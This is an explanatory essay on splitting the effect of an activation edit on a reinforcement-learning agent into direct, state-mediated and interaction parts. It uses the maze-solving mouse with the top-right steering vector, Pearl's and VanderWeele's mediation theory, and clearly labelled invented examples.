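# Why the direct and environment-mediated effects of editing an agent do not add up to the total

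## An edited agent in a loop with its environment

In reinforcement learning, an agent is a system that observes its environment, acts on it, and observes the result. Many agents use a neural network to turn each observation into an action. Researchers can alter such an agent without retraining it by editing the numbers that the network computes between observation and action. Because the agent's actions affect what it observes next, the edit changes its behaviour by two routes. The agent acts differently in situations it would have met without the edit, and its new actions lead it into different situations. Separating the two routes is a problem of mediation analysis, the part of statistics that divides a cause's effect among the paths by which it reaches an outcome.

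*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies a network that moves a mouse through randomly generated mazes towards a piece of cheese. Langosco and colleagues had trained the network with the cheese always in the top-right 5 × 5 squares. When the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top right, and in some mazes it reaches neither. Mini and colleagues added a fixed list of numbers, the "top-right vector", to the network's internal activity at every step. In one maze they plot, the mouse settles towards the bottom right without this edit and travels to the extreme top-right corner with it.

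Suppose that, over many runs, the mouse visits the corner more often after the edit. Part of the increase may come from squares that the mouse would have crossed anyway, where it now turns towards the corner more often. Part may come from the mouse spending more time on other squares, from which even the unedited network would have gone on to the corner. These mazes contain no loops, so exactly one shortest path joins any two squares. A single different turn at a junction can therefore put the mouse in a branch that it would not otherwise have entered, and its next moves all happen there. How much of the increase comes from each of these two sources?

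Mini and colleagues took 100 mazes and looked at the decision square in each, where the path to the cheese splits from the path to the corner. Adding the vector raised the probability of stepping towards the corner. This measures the edit's effect on the mouse's choice at a fixed square. They do not count visits to squares, so their figures don't show how much of the total effect comes from the edited mouse reaching different squares.

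### Policy, states and the edit

A **policy** is the agent's rule for choosing actions. For each input, it assigns a probability to every available action. The mouse can move in any of four directions or do nothing. A **state** is the situation of the agent and its environment at one time step. In the maze, it consists of the layout of the walls and the positions of the cheese and the mouse.

What the agent observes can fall short of the full state, as OpenAI's *Part 1*, an introduction to the key concepts of reinforcement learning, points out. The maze network avoids this complication. It receives an image of 64 × 64 pixels that shows the maze, and according to the project's earlier blog post, also titled *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, it has no memory. One image is its whole input. (For an agent with memory, the input also includes whatever the agent has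 kept from earlier steps.)

A **rollout** is one run of the agent in its environment, with the policy choosing every action. The **state distribution** of a policy is the share of steps it spends in each state across many rollouts. A researcher can use the network alone to work out how an edit changes the next action in a given state. The edit's effect on the state distribution also depends on how the environment responds to each action, which researchers usually can't know without running the agent.

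An **activation edit** changes the intermediate numbers, called activations, that a network computes while it processes an input. The network's weights, the parameters fixed by training, stay as they were. Das, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Multirobot Behavior via Closed-Loop Affine Activation Editing*, write the operation in a general form. They split the network at some layer into an earlier part F and a later part G. The earlier part turns an observation o into an activation x = F(o), and the later part turns x into an action. The edit replaces x by x′ before G runs. For the top-right vector v, the replacement is

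x′ = x + αv,

where the number α sets the strength and equals 1 in the main maze experiments.

Turner, who supervised the maze project, describes making v by running the network on two images, each with the mouse on its starting square. One showed an ordinary maze, and the other showed the same maze with an open path added to the absolute top-right corner. He recorded the activations about halfway through the network each time, and the vector is the difference between the two recordings, 32,768 numbers. He then added it to the activations as the mouse moved to other squares. The vector stays the same from square to square, but the activations change and the later layers are nonlinear, so the same edit can change the policy a lot on one square and hardly at all on another. In one of Turner's mazes, most of the effect is in the upper right quadrant, and in one of the smaller mazes, the same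 procedure has no visible effect anywhere.

Other groups have since edited agents in similar loops. *Policy Gradient Steering* (2026) gives a trained gridworld agent a preference between two routes to its goal without changing its weights. Das and colleagues edit a policy that flies teams of quadrotors and note that such edits affect future observations as well as the current action.

A **mediator** is a variable through which a cause acts on an outcome. Here the cause is the edit, the outcome is some measure of behaviour, and the mediator is the set of states the agent reaches. The original and edited policies are the agent's rules for choosing actions before and after the edit. The original states are those the original policy reaches when it runs freely, and the edited states are those the edited policy reaches. The environment is the same in both cases.

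### Four averages

The outcome throughout is the average per step of a score f(s, a), which assigns a number to taking action a in state s. The score can be the reward the agent collects, or an indicator of whether it shows some behaviour. For the mouse, the score is 1 when the action is the first step of the shortest path to the corner and 0 otherwise, so the average is the share of steps on which the mouse heads for the corner.

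The score has to depend on the mouse's action for the comparison to detect a different choice in the same place. A count of the steps the mouse spends on the corner square depends only on the states, so swapping the policy while keeping the states would leave it unchanged. The whole effect of the edit would then be attributed to the mouse's location, whatever had changed inside the network.

Pairing each of the two policies with each of the two sets of states gives four averages. In each average's label, the first digit stands for the policy and the second for the states, with 0 for original and 1 for edited.

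| | Original states | Edited states |
|---|---|---|
| **Original policy** | B00: free runs of the original agent | B01: original policy reads the edited agent's recording |
| **Edited policy** | B10: edited policy reads the original agent's recording | B11: free runs of the edited agent |

One formula covers all four. Write π_i(a | s) for the probability that policy i gives to action a in state s, and d_j(s) for the share of steps that agent j spends in state s when it runs freely. Then

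B_ij = Σ_s d_j(s) Σ_a π_i(a | s) f(s, a).

The inner sum is the expected score of policy i in one state. The outer sum averages this over the states that agent j reached.

B00 and B11 come from free runs, in which the researcher runs each agent in the same collection of mazes and saves the input at every step. Episodes end when the mouse reaches the cheese, so they differ in length, and an edit that draws the mouse away from the cheese can make them longer. Pooling all steps gives long episodes more weight. The researcher may accept that or reweight the episodes, but must use the same weighting rule for all four averages.

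Calculating B10 and B01 requires a second pass, using the saved images. For B10, the researcher feeds each image from the original agent's runs to the network with the vector switched on, reads off the five action probabilities, and uses them to calculate the expected score in that state. B10 is the mean of these expected scores over the recording. The researcher calculates B01 the same way, using images from the edited agent's runs with the vector switched off. The recording must contain inputs rather than activations, because the network has to recompute its activations under the replayed policy. The replayed policy's actions are never carried out, so the next image is always the next one in the recording.

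Reading probabilities instead of sampling actions also removes one source of chance variation. B00 and B11 can be read the same way, so one procedure applied to two recordings can give all four numbers. If the score is a reward that depends on what happens next, the researcher also needs the expected reward for each action in each recorded state. This can come from a known reward rule or from restoring the simulator to that state and taking one step.

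Invented numbers make the calculation concrete. Suppose that the original mouse's recording holds 100 states, 80 in the lower part of a maze and 20 in its right-most column. In the lower part, both policies head for the corner with probability 0.7. In the right-most column, the original policy does so with probability 0.2 and the edited policy with probability 0.9. Then

B00 = 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.60,

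B10 = 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.74.

With the states held fixed, the edit raises the average by 0.14, and all of that increase comes from a fifth of the recording. B01 and B11 would use the same four probabilities, weighted by the mix of squares the edited mouse visits.

Replaying one agent's recording through another network also has uses outside mediation analysis. *REVEAL* (2026) runs the text records of leading language-model agents through a separate, frozen model to read that model's activations. Computing the crossed averages requires only the second network's action probabilities.

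### Outcomes at the end of an episode

Replay works for the per-step score because that score depends on one state and one action. Whether the mouse reaches the corner by the end of the episode depends on the whole path. For example, the original mouse may have turned right at a junction and ended in a dead end. Given the image at that junction, the edited policy may assign a probability of 0.9 to going up. But the recording contains only the squares that followed the right turn, so it doesn't show where going up would have led.

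A researcher can also restore the simulator to the junction, make the mouse go up, and let the run continue. This requires new rollouts and a choice of which policy acts after the first changed step. If the edited policy continues, the mouse soon leaves the original states. If the original policy resumes, the result is the effect of a single edited step, including its later consequences. Either quantity may be useful, but it measures something different from B10. The per-step average doesn't require this choice, because it scores each recorded state without changing the sequence.

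### Total, direct and state-mediated effects

The **total effect** of the edit is B11 − B00, the change an observer sees when comparing free runs of the two agents.

The **direct effect** is the change from swapping the policy while holding the states fixed, which is B10 − B00 at the original states. The **state-mediated effect** is the change from swapping the states while holding the policy fixed, which is B01 − B00 under the original policy. Both effects can also be measured at the edited end, where the direct effect is B11 − B01 and the state-mediated effect is B11 − B10. Unless noted otherwise, the terms here refer to the versions that start from the unedited agent, B00.

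These definitions follow *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013), which dates from 2001. Pearl considers a cause X that changes from a reference value to a new value, an intermediate variable Z and an outcome Y. The natural direct effect is the change in Y when X changes but Z keeps its distribution under the reference value. The natural indirect effect is the change in Y when X stays at the reference value but Z takes the distribution it would have under the new value. If X is the edit, Z the states and Y the per-step score, Pearl's formulas for these effects in the simplest causal model become exactly B10 − B00 and B01 − B00.

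### Why medicine has to infer what a simulator can measure

Pearl's running example is a drug that causes headaches. Patients with headaches take aspirin, which may act on the disease or alter how well the drug works. The counterpart of B10 is the recovery rate if every patient took the drug but only as much aspirin as they would have taken without the drug. An ordinary trial cannot produce that combination, because once a patient has been treated, the investigator cannot observe how much aspirin that patient would have taken untreated. As Pearl notes, following the epidemiologists Robins and Greenland, the investigator would have to test the same patients both with and without treatment, which is rarely feasible. Randomising people into two groups does not help, since each person still appears in only one of them.

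Investigators therefore have to make assumptions to infer the crossed quantity. Pearl's main condition is that, among patients with the same background characteristics, the amount of aspirin a patient would take without the drug must be independent of how he would respond to any given combination of drug and aspirin. These characteristics must be ones that neither the drug nor the aspirin affects. For example, if severely ill patients both take more aspirin and respond less to the drug, the study has to record severity. When the condition holds, experiments that randomise the drug and the aspirin can supply the missing average, but observational data alone require further conditions. Pearl adds that investigators can meaningfully defend such independence assumptions only with a causal model of how the variables arise.

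*Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments* (2012) argues that a natural direct effect has empirical meaning only if someone makes clear how to carry out the intervention behind it. For the maze agent, that intervention is replay. The researcher can show the network the same image with the vector on and then with the vector off, as often as needed. The earlier reading does not affect the later one, so replay removes the problem of testing twice.

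Pearl's independence condition also holds by construction. The maze network's action probabilities depend only on the image and whether the vector is on, not on how the mouse reached its square, so there is no hidden counterpart to severity of illness. This requires the recording to include everything the network reads. Sampling error remains, because a finite set of rollouts only approximates the two state distributions.

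The simulator's specific contribution is to generate the states that the edited agent reaches. Someone has to run the edited agent to find out where it goes, and in a simulator this takes computing time and harms nobody. A physical robot can also record its observations for replay, but recording the states it reaches after the edit requires a real flight or drive.

We can now use the four averages to answer the original question about the mouse. Swapping only the policy changes the average by B10 − B00, and swapping only the states changes it by B01 − B00. Letting the edited agent run freely swaps both, which changes the average by B11 − B00. The question is whether the first two changes add up to the third or leave an interaction term.

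## The interaction term and the three-way split

In general, the two changes do not add up to the total. The amount left over is the **interaction term**, B11 − B10 − B01 + B00. Once it is included, the sum is exact:

B11 − B00 = (B10 − B00) + (B01 − B00) + (B11 − B10 − B01 + B00).

Collecting the terms on the right confirms the identity. B10 and B01 each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. B00 appears twice with a minus sign and once with a plus sign, which leaves B11 − B00. The identity is arithmetic, so it holds for any agent, environment and score.

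### Change in visits times change in behaviour

Write g_i(s) for the expected score of policy i in state s, which is the inner sum in the earlier formula for B_ij. Each average is then Σ_s d_j(s) g_i(s). Swapping the policy at the original states changes the average by

B10 − B00 = Σ_s d_0(s) [g_1(s) − g_0(s)],

and swapping it at the edited states changes the average by

B11 − B01 = Σ_s d_1(s) [g_1(s) − g_0(s)].

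The brackets are the same in both lines, and only the weights differ. Subtracting the upper line from the lower one gives the interaction term:

B11 − B10 − B01 + B00 = Σ_s [d_1(s) − d_0(s)] × [g_1(s) − g_0(s)].

For each state, the formula multiplies the change in how often the agent visits it by the change in how the agent behaves there, then adds up the results. The sum is positive when the edited agent spends more time in states where the edit raises the score most, and negative when the agent moves towards states where the edit raises the score little or lowers it.

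The interaction term is zero if the edit leaves the state distribution unchanged, because every first factor is then zero. It is also zero if the edit leaves the expected score unchanged in every state. The direct effect is then zero too, and the total change comes entirely from a shift in how often the agent visits each state.

The interaction term is also zero when an edit changes the score by the same amount in every state. The shares of steps sum to 1 before and after the edit, so the changes in those shares sum to zero, and multiplying them all by one constant still gives zero. Positive and negative products can also cancel, so the term can be zero even when the edit acts very differently in different states.

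In a linear model, the effect of one variable on another does not depend on the level at which a third is held. Pearl (2014), in *Interpretation and Identification of Causal Mediation*, calls this property effect constancy. His example is a teaching programme that affects exam scores both directly and by changing how much homework students do. In the linear version, an extra hour of homework adds the same number of points whether or not the student is in the programme, so the direct and indirect effects sum to the total.

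Fu (2024), in *Extracting Mechanisms from Heterogeneous Effects*, points out that linear structural models make this assumption implicitly. The effects estimated from such a model add up only because it has no interaction term. Lee (2024), in *Direct, indirect, and interaction effects based on principal stratification*, includes this term in the outcome equation as the product of treatment and mediator, which the standard approach of Baron and Kenny omits.

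### Two rooms

In this example with invented numbers, an agent moves between a hall and a side room, each treated as a single state. The score is 1 on a step where the agent shows a given behaviour and 0 otherwise, so the average score is the rate of that behaviour.

| | Share of steps, original agent | Share of steps, edited agent | Behaviour rate, original policy | Behaviour rate, edited policy |
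|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hall** | 90% | 40% | 10% | 15% |
| **Room** | 10% | 60% | 20% | 70% |

The four averages are

B00 = 0.9 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.11,

B10 = 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 0.70 = 0.205,

B01 = 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.6 × 0.20 = 0.16,

B11 = 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.6 × 0.70 = 0.48.

The total effect of 0.37 is the sum of a direct effect of 0.095, a state-mediated effect of 0.05, and an interaction of 0.225. Summing the interaction over states also gives 0.225, since the hall contributes −0.5 × 0.05 = −0.025 and the room contributes 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

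A researcher who measured the two effects separately and added them would predict a rise of 0.145, less than 40% of the actual rise. Both measurements are correct, but the original agent is in the room on only a tenth of its recorded steps, so the large change in behaviour there has little effect on B10. The edited agent's recording includes many steps in the room, but for B01 the researcher replays it through the original policy, which behaves there as before. Only B11 combines many visits to the room with the new behaviour there.

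Keeping the same shares of steps and changing the behaviour rates produces quite different splits:

| Rate in the hall | Rate in the room | Direct | State-mediated | Interaction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% → 15% | 20% → 25% | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 10% → 50% | 90% → 95% | 0.365 | 0.40 | −0.175 | 0.59 |
| 10% → 20% | 40% → 0% | 0.05 | 0.15 | −0.25 | −0.05 |

If the edit raises the rate of the behaviour by five percentage points in both places, the separate effects add up exactly to the total. When the rate in the room goes from 90% to 95%, the interaction is negative because the original policy is already near the ceiling there. It shows the behaviour almost every time it is in the room, so moving the agent there achieves most of what the edit could have achieved by changing its choices. The separate effects sum to 0.765, which is more than the total.

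When the edit lowers the rate in the room from 40% to zero, both separate effects are positive but the total is negative, so someone who had only the two separate measurements would get the direction of the change wrong. The direct effect is positive because the edit encourages the behaviour in the hall, where the original agent spends nearly all its time. The environment-mediated effect is positive because the edited agent spends most of its steps in the room, where the original policy often shows the behaviour. The total is negative because the edited agent never shows the behaviour in the room.

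For the maze-solving mouse, the interaction could be positive or negative, so its sign has to be calculated from the four averages. In the maze where the top-right vector acts mostly in the upper right quadrant, the interaction is positive if the edited mouse spends more of its steps there and the vector's effect raises the score. On squares where the unedited mouse already heads for the corner almost every time, the vector can add little, so more visits to those squares push the interaction toward negative.

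### A door and a coin

In the most extreme case, both separate effects are zero. Suppose an agent starts outside a closed door with a coin behind it. The original agent never opens the door, and would walk past the coin if it were placed inside the room. The edit makes the agent open the door and take the coin. Each step's score is the number of coins taken on that step, and the edited agent takes one coin in a ten-step episode.

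B00 is zero because the original agent takes no coins. B10 is zero because the original agent's recording contains only the area outside the door, where no choice can pick up a coin. B01 is zero because the original policy, shown the edited agent's view of the coin, walks past it. B11 is 0.1, so the total effect of 0.1 is all interaction. It comes from the one state with the coin in reach. The edit raises the share of steps spent in that state from 0 to 0.1 and the expected score there from 0 to 1.

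The two policies can differ at the original states even when the direct effect on coins is zero. In the recording made outside the door, the edited policy would open the door and the original policy would not, so a score that counted door openings would show a direct effect. The split describes how an edit changes one chosen score, and the same edit can split differently under another score.

This example has the same structure as one from Pearl and Mackenzie, in which a drug activates certain proteins and then attacks the disease together with them. As *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* retells it, the direct effect is zero because the drug is useless without the activated proteins, and the indirect effect is zero because the activated proteins are useless without the drug, even though the drug works. In *Direct and Indirect Effects*, Pearl had earlier described a patient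 who takes aspirin only if treated, and for whom the treatment works only with aspirin. This patient has no natural direct effect, because holding aspirin at its untreated level of zero removes the treatment's benefit. If aspirin alone does nothing for the disease, the indirect effect is also zero.

Pearl also put numbers on a milder version with an enzyme as the mediator, which Peña (2023), in *Alternative Measures of Direct and Indirect Effects*, works through again. The drug raises the share of patients who have the enzyme from 40% to 75%. Among patients with the enzyme, the recovery rate is 80% with the drug and 30% without it. Among patients without the enzyme, it is 40% with the drug and 20% without. With the drug in the place of the edit and the enzyme in the place of the states,

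B00 = 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.24,

B10 = 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.56,

B01 = 0.75 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.275,

B11 = 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.70.

The total effect on recovery is 0.46, made up of 0.32 direct, 0.035 indirect and 0.105 interaction. The interaction is the increase in the share of patients with the enzyme (0.35) multiplied by the drug's additional benefit in patients who have it (0.3).

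Pearl uses the example to assess two cheaper drugs. One would act on the disease without raising the enzyme, and by his calculation it would lose 30% of the original drug's effect. The other would only raise the enzyme, and it would lose 91%. These losses sum to more than 100% because both drugs lose the interaction. An investigator who read the 30% as the enzyme's contribution and the 91% as the direct action's would count the interaction, 0.105, twice.

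### Why neural policies tend to produce the term

When an edit changes both the agent's choices and where it spends its steps, the interaction is zero, barring coincidence, only if the edit changes the score equally in all the states whose share of steps changes. Equal changes are unlikely in neural policies, partly because of how these policies turn numbers into probabilities.

The last layer of a typical policy network computes a number for each action, called a **logit**, and then converts the logits into probabilities. Adding 2 to one action's logit multiplies the odds of that action against all the others by e², or about 7.4. How much the probability changes depends on its starting value. An action with probability 0.50 has odds of 1 to 1, and the edit raises them to 7.4 to 1, a probability of 0.88. An action with probability 0.01 has odds of 1 to 99, and the same edit raises its probability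 to only 0.07. An action with probability 0.99 gains less than 0.01, because a probability cannot exceed 1.

So even an edit that adds exactly the same amount to a logit in every state will have unequal effects on behaviour. Take the hall and the room again, with the same shares of steps as before. Let the original policy show the behaviour with probability 0.01 in the hall and 0.50 in the room, and let the edit add 2 to the logit in both. The total effect is about 0.50, of which about 0.09 is direct, 0.25 is state-mediated and 0.16 is interaction. If the original probabilities are instead 0.50 in the hall and 0.99 in the room, the same edit produces an interaction of about −0.19. (A researcher who scored logits instead of probabilities would find no interaction in either case, so the term depends on the scale of the score.)

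Real activation edits are less uniform than this, because the layers after the edit are nonlinear. Many networks contain units that output their input when it is positive and output zero otherwise. Suppose an edit adds 1 to the input of such a unit. If the input was 2, the output rises from 2 to 3. If the input was −3, the output stays at zero. Which units are active depends on what the agent currently observes.

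The other factor in the product, the change in visits, usually follows from the change in actions. If the agent's actions did not affect its next observation, the original and edited agents would visit the same states, and the edit would produce no interaction, however unequal its effects were across those states.

A researcher therefore has little reason to assume in advance that the interaction term is zero. None of this determines its sign or whether it is large enough to matter.

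### VanderWeele's decomposition

Splitting a total effect into these three parts is an established method in epidemiology. VanderWeele (2013), in *A Three-way Decomposition of a Total Effect*, shows that what researchers often take as the indirect effect combines a "pure" indirect effect and a mediated interactive effect. Adding the direct effect gives the total.

Lee writes out the formula for a treatment and a mediator that are each either absent or present. Let M_0 and M_1 be a person's mediator without and with the treatment, and let Y_dm be the outcome when the treatment is set to d and the mediator to m. The mediated interactive effect is the average of

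(Y_11 − Y_10 − Y_01 + Y_00) × (M_1 − M_0).

The left bracket is how much the treatment's effect differs between people with the mediator and the same people without it. The right bracket is the treatment's effect on the mediator. The terms correspond to the agent's case as follows:

| VanderWeele's term | For an edited agent | Formula | Two-room value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct effect | Swap the policy at the original states | B10 − B00 | 0.095 |
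| Pure indirect effect | Swap the states under the original policy | B01 − B00 | 0.05 |
| Mediated interactive effect | The interaction term | B11 − B10 − B01 + B00 | 0.225 |

VanderWeele splits the indirect effect measured with the treatment present. For the agent, this is the state-mediated effect under the edited policy, B11 − B10. In the two-room example it is 0.275, the sum of 0.05 and 0.225.

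An agent has many more than two states, so the formula for an absent or present mediator needs extending. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* gives the general form for one person as a sum over mediator values. Each term multiplies the change in whether the mediator takes that value by the treatment's effect at that value minus its effect at a reference value. This is the earlier sum over states with a constant subtracted from every change in behaviour. The constant does not change the sum, because the changes in visits add up to zero. With the hall as the reference, the sum is 0.5 × (0.50 − 0.05) = 0.225, as before.

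However, the contributions of single states change. Earlier, the hall contributed −0.025 and the room 0.25. With the hall as the reference, the hall contributes 0 and the room 0.225. A researcher can therefore report the size of the interaction without choosing a reference state, but a statement such as "the room accounts for 0.25 of it" depends on the choice.

Lee objects that VanderWeele's third term is zero for a person who would have the mediator with or without the treatment, because M_1 − M_0 is zero, even though the treatment and the mediator may well interact in that person. Lee prefers a version of the split that multiplies the left bracket by M_1 alone. This version counts as interaction any extra effect that the treatment has in people who have the mediator when treated, whether or not the treatment caused the mediator.

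For a drug and an enzyme this is reasonable, since "no enzyme" is a natural baseline. An agent's states usually have no such baseline, and Lee's method covers only mediators with two values. Applied to the hall and the room, it gives an interaction of 0.27 if the hall counts as the mediator's absence and −0.18 if the room does. VanderWeele's term is 0.225 either way. It also isolates how much of the change arises because the edit moved the agent to states where the edit has a different effect, which is what someone studying an edited agent wants to know here. Its drawback, which Lee identifies, is that if the edit acts unevenly across states but the agent visits them exactly as often as before, the direct effect includes all of that unevenness.

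### Is the interaction only a nuisance?

A two-part account is easier to report and remember, and some researchers prefer to fold the interaction into one of the other two effects. The arguments for choosing either effect are equally good. The extra change would not have occurred if the edited agent had stayed in the original states, which supports counting it as state-mediated, but it also would not have occurred if the policy had stayed the same in the new states, which supports counting it as direct. In the two-room example, the interaction is larger than the other two effects combined, so whichever effect absorbs it becomes the larger one.

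Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, argue that the interaction term can correspond to a process that doctors and biologists already recognise, and give hypothetical examples. They are responding to the complaint that the term is a statistical nuisance that blurs the line between direct and indirect effects.

One of these is damage that heals. Acid reflux can inflame the oesophagus, and the inflammation can lead to cancer. In their simplified account, the inflammation subsides if the reflux stops, so it leads to cancer only while the reflux continues. The effect of reflux on cancer is then mediated interaction. They contrast this with high radiation exposure, which causes infertility by damaging the gonads. That damage remains after the exposure ends, so the effect is pure mediation. Removing the cause after the damage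 has appeared therefore still helps the reflux patient, but is too late for the patient exposed to radiation.

One of their examples is the clownfish. All clownfish are born male, and one adult male in each group becomes female. The group of males is the cause, the female is the mediator, and offspring are the outcome. Neither males alone nor a female alone can produce offspring, so the group's whole effect on offspring is mediated interaction.

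Ikram and VanderWeele also give the conditions that must hold for the total effect to be entirely interaction, assuming that the cause never prevents the mediator or the outcome and that the mediator never prevents the outcome. The door and coin example meets each condition. Without the edit, the agent never reaches the coin. Away from the coin, the edit has no effect on coins taken. The edit brings the agent to the coin, but under the original policy the agent would not take it even if it were there.

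The examples give good reason to report the interaction term separately, but only limited reason to read a mechanism into it. Ikram and VanderWeele chose them for clarity, and they say that mediated interaction and pure mediation occur together in many real diseases. In a neural policy, an edit that shifts the logits equally in every state can also produce a sizeable interaction, because probabilities are bounded between 0 and 1, as the logit calculation shows. A large term may therefore come from a dependence like the one between the door and the coin, or from the nonlinear conversion of logits to probabilities.

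Separate reporting does preserve the distinction between the reflux patient and the radiation patient, which also applies to agents. If a researcher switches the edit off at a randomly chosen step of the edited agent's runs, the original policy acts in the edited states on that step, so the expected score is B01. In the two-room example, the score drops from 0.48 to 0.16. The 0.32 that disappears is the sum of the direct effect and the interaction. The 0.05 that remains above the original agent's 0.11 is the state-mediated effect, and it lasts only until the original policy has led the agent somewhere else. If the researcher had included the interaction in the state-mediated effect and reported it as 0.275, a reader would reasonably have expected most of the change to remain after the edit was switched off.

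## How the reference condition and the scale change the split

An account with only two parts can still add up exactly, and a researcher can build one in two ways. Turning the original agent into the edited one takes two swaps, one of the policy and one of the states. If the policy goes first, the averages run from B00 through B10 to B11:

B11 − B00 = (B10 − B00) + (B11 − B10).

If the states go first, the averages run through B01 instead:

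B11 − B00 = (B01 − B00) + (B11 − B01).

The middle average cancels in each line, so both splits are exact for any agent and any score. In the two-room example, where B00, B10, B01 and B11 are 0.11, 0.205, 0.16 and 0.48, they give very different accounts of the same edit:

| Order of the swaps | Direct effect | State-mediated effect | Total | Direct share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Policy first** | 0.095, at original states | 0.275, with edited policy | 0.37 | 26% |
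| **States first** | 0.32, at edited states | 0.05, with original policy | 0.37 | 86% |

Two researchers could do the arithmetic correctly on the same recordings, and one could report that the edit works mostly by moving the agent into the room while the other reports that it works mostly by changing the agent's choices.

The two direct effects differ by the interaction term, 0.225, because the effect of whichever swap comes last includes it. Their shares of the total therefore differ by 61 percentage points. Economists face the same problem when they explain a change in wages or inequality by altering one factor after another. Biewen (2012), in *Additive Decompositions with Interaction Effects*, proves that with any number of factors, each factor's contribution is the same in every order if and only if all the interactions among the factors are zero.

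### Pure and total effects

Both splits go back to Robins and Greenland (1992), in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, and so do the names that epidemiologists use for their parts. A "pure" effect is the effect of one swap while the other factor stays in its original condition. A "total" effect is the effect of the same swap while the other factor is in its new condition. (This use of "total" has nothing to do with the total effect of the edit, B11 − B00.)

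| | Pure | Total |
|---|---|---|
| **Direct effect** | B10 − B00 = 0.095 | B11 − B01 = 0.32 |
| **State-mediated effect** | B01 − B00 = 0.05 | B11 − B10 = 0.275 |

An exact split pairs a pure direct effect with a total indirect effect, or a total direct effect with a pure indirect effect. Adding the two pure effects leaves out the interaction and gives 0.145, while adding the two total effects counts it twice and gives 0.595. Columbia Public Health's *Causal Mediation* explains that the choice of pair determines whether the direct or the indirect effect includes the interaction.

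Authors use "natural" for either pair. Pearl defines the natural indirect effect with the treatment absent, whereas *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* defines it with the treatment present. For the two rooms, this effect is therefore 0.05 by one definition and 0.275 by the other. Course slides from the University of Washington give the states-first version as an alternative and illustrate the choice between variants with a flu vaccine that works partly by raising antibody levels. The vaccine's direct effect could mean its effect at the antibody levels patients would have without it, or at the levels they would have with it.

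Robins and Greenland also show that even a randomised crossover trial, in which each patient spends time with and without the exposure, cannot separate direct from indirect effects without special assumptions. Each exact split needs one of the crossed averages, which neither such a trial nor free runs of the two agents provide.

Pearl arrived at the same pairing in 2001 by considering a change and its reverse. His theorem states that the total effect of a change equals its direct effect minus the indirect effect of the reverse change. For an edited agent, the reverse change is removing the edit. Suppose that a researcher starts with the edited agent in the two rooms, keeps the edited policy, and puts back the original states. The average falls from 0.48 to 0.205, so the indirect effect of the reverse change is −0.275, and

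0.095 − (−0.275) = 0.37.

The theorem also holds with the direct and indirect effects exchanged. The indirect effect of adding the edit is 0.05 and the direct effect of removing it is −0.32, so the total effect is again 0.05 − (−0.32) = 0.37.

The minus sign looks odd because people expect the two effects to add, as they do in a linear model. Pearl explains that in such a model, undoing a change has an effect equal and opposite to that of making it. This isn't true in the two rooms. Moving the original policy from the original states to the edited ones raises the average by 0.05, but moving the edited policy from the edited states to the original ones lowers it by 0.275.

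### When the direct effect changes sign

The choice of order can also reverse the direction of an effect. Keep the same shares of steps, so that the original agent spends 10% of them in the room and the edited agent 60%. The original policy again shows the behaviour at a rate of 10% in the hall and 20% in the room. This time the edit adds 0.05 to the rate in the hall and subtracts 0.10 from the rate in the room. The direct effect at the original states is

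0.9 × 0.05 − 0.1 × 0.10 = +0.035,

and at the edited states it is

0.4 × 0.05 − 0.6 × 0.10 = −0.04.

The state-mediated effect also changes sign. The original policy shows the behaviour more often in the room than in the hall, so moving it towards the room raises the average by 0.05, but the edited policy shows the behaviour less often in the room, so the same move lowers the average by 0.025. The total effect is 0.01 in either order. Changing the policy first gives a direct effect of 0.035 and a state-mediated effect of −0.025, while changing the states first gives a direct effect of −0.04 and a state-mediated effect of 0.05.

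Percentages of the total are not useful here because the parts have opposite signs and the total is close to zero. The direct share is 350% in one order and −400% in the other.

The direct effect can change sign with the mix of states only if the edit raises the expected score in some states and lowers it in others. A researcher who has replayed both policies can check this by comparing their expected scores in each state. With the numbers above, the direct effect is zero when the agent spends a third of its steps in the room. The original agent spends less than a third of its steps there, and the edited agent spends more.

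If the developer wants to suppress the behaviour, testing the edit only on the original agent's recording would be misleading. The edit appears to make the agent's choices worse on that recording, but it makes them better in the states that the edited agent actually reaches.

### Holding the agent in one fixed state

Both versions of the direct effect average over states that one of the agents reaches by itself. A researcher can instead choose one state in advance, such as a standard test prompt for a language model or the starting square of a maze, and compare the two policies only there. The difference is the **controlled direct effect**. With g_i(s) again standing for the expected score of policy i in state s, and s* for the chosen state, it is

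g_1(s*) − g_0(s*).

Pearl calls this approach prescriptive, in contrast to the descriptive approach behind natural effects. In his aspirin example, the prescriptive question is how well the drug works if every patient takes the same set dose of aspirin, rather than the amount he would usually take without the drug. Investigators can answer this with an ordinary experiment that randomises both the drug and the aspirin, without knowing anyone's habits. The approach is similarly convenient for an agent because the test needs no rollouts. Mini and colleagues' measurements at the decision squares were controlled direct effects, one for each maze.

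VanderWeele's four-way decomposition of 2014 connects this test to the total effect. It divides the direct effect at the original states into the controlled direct effect and a remainder, the **reference interaction**. In the general formulas that *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* gives, the remainder is the direct effect minus the controlled direct effect. Written over an agent's states, it is

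Σ_s d_0(s) × {[g_1(s) − g_0(s)] − [g_1(s*) − g_0(s*)]},

where d_0(s) is the original agent's share of steps in state s. The reference interaction corrects for the fact that the original agent spends time in states where the edit has a different effect from the one at s*. It would be needed even if the edit never moved the agent anywhere. The other two parts are the same as before:

| Part of the total effect | Hall as reference | Room as reference |
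|---|---|---|
| Controlled direct effect | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Reference interaction | 0.045 | −0.405 |
| Interaction term | 0.225 | 0.225 |
| State-mediated effect, original policy | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| **Total effect** | 0.37 | 0.37 |

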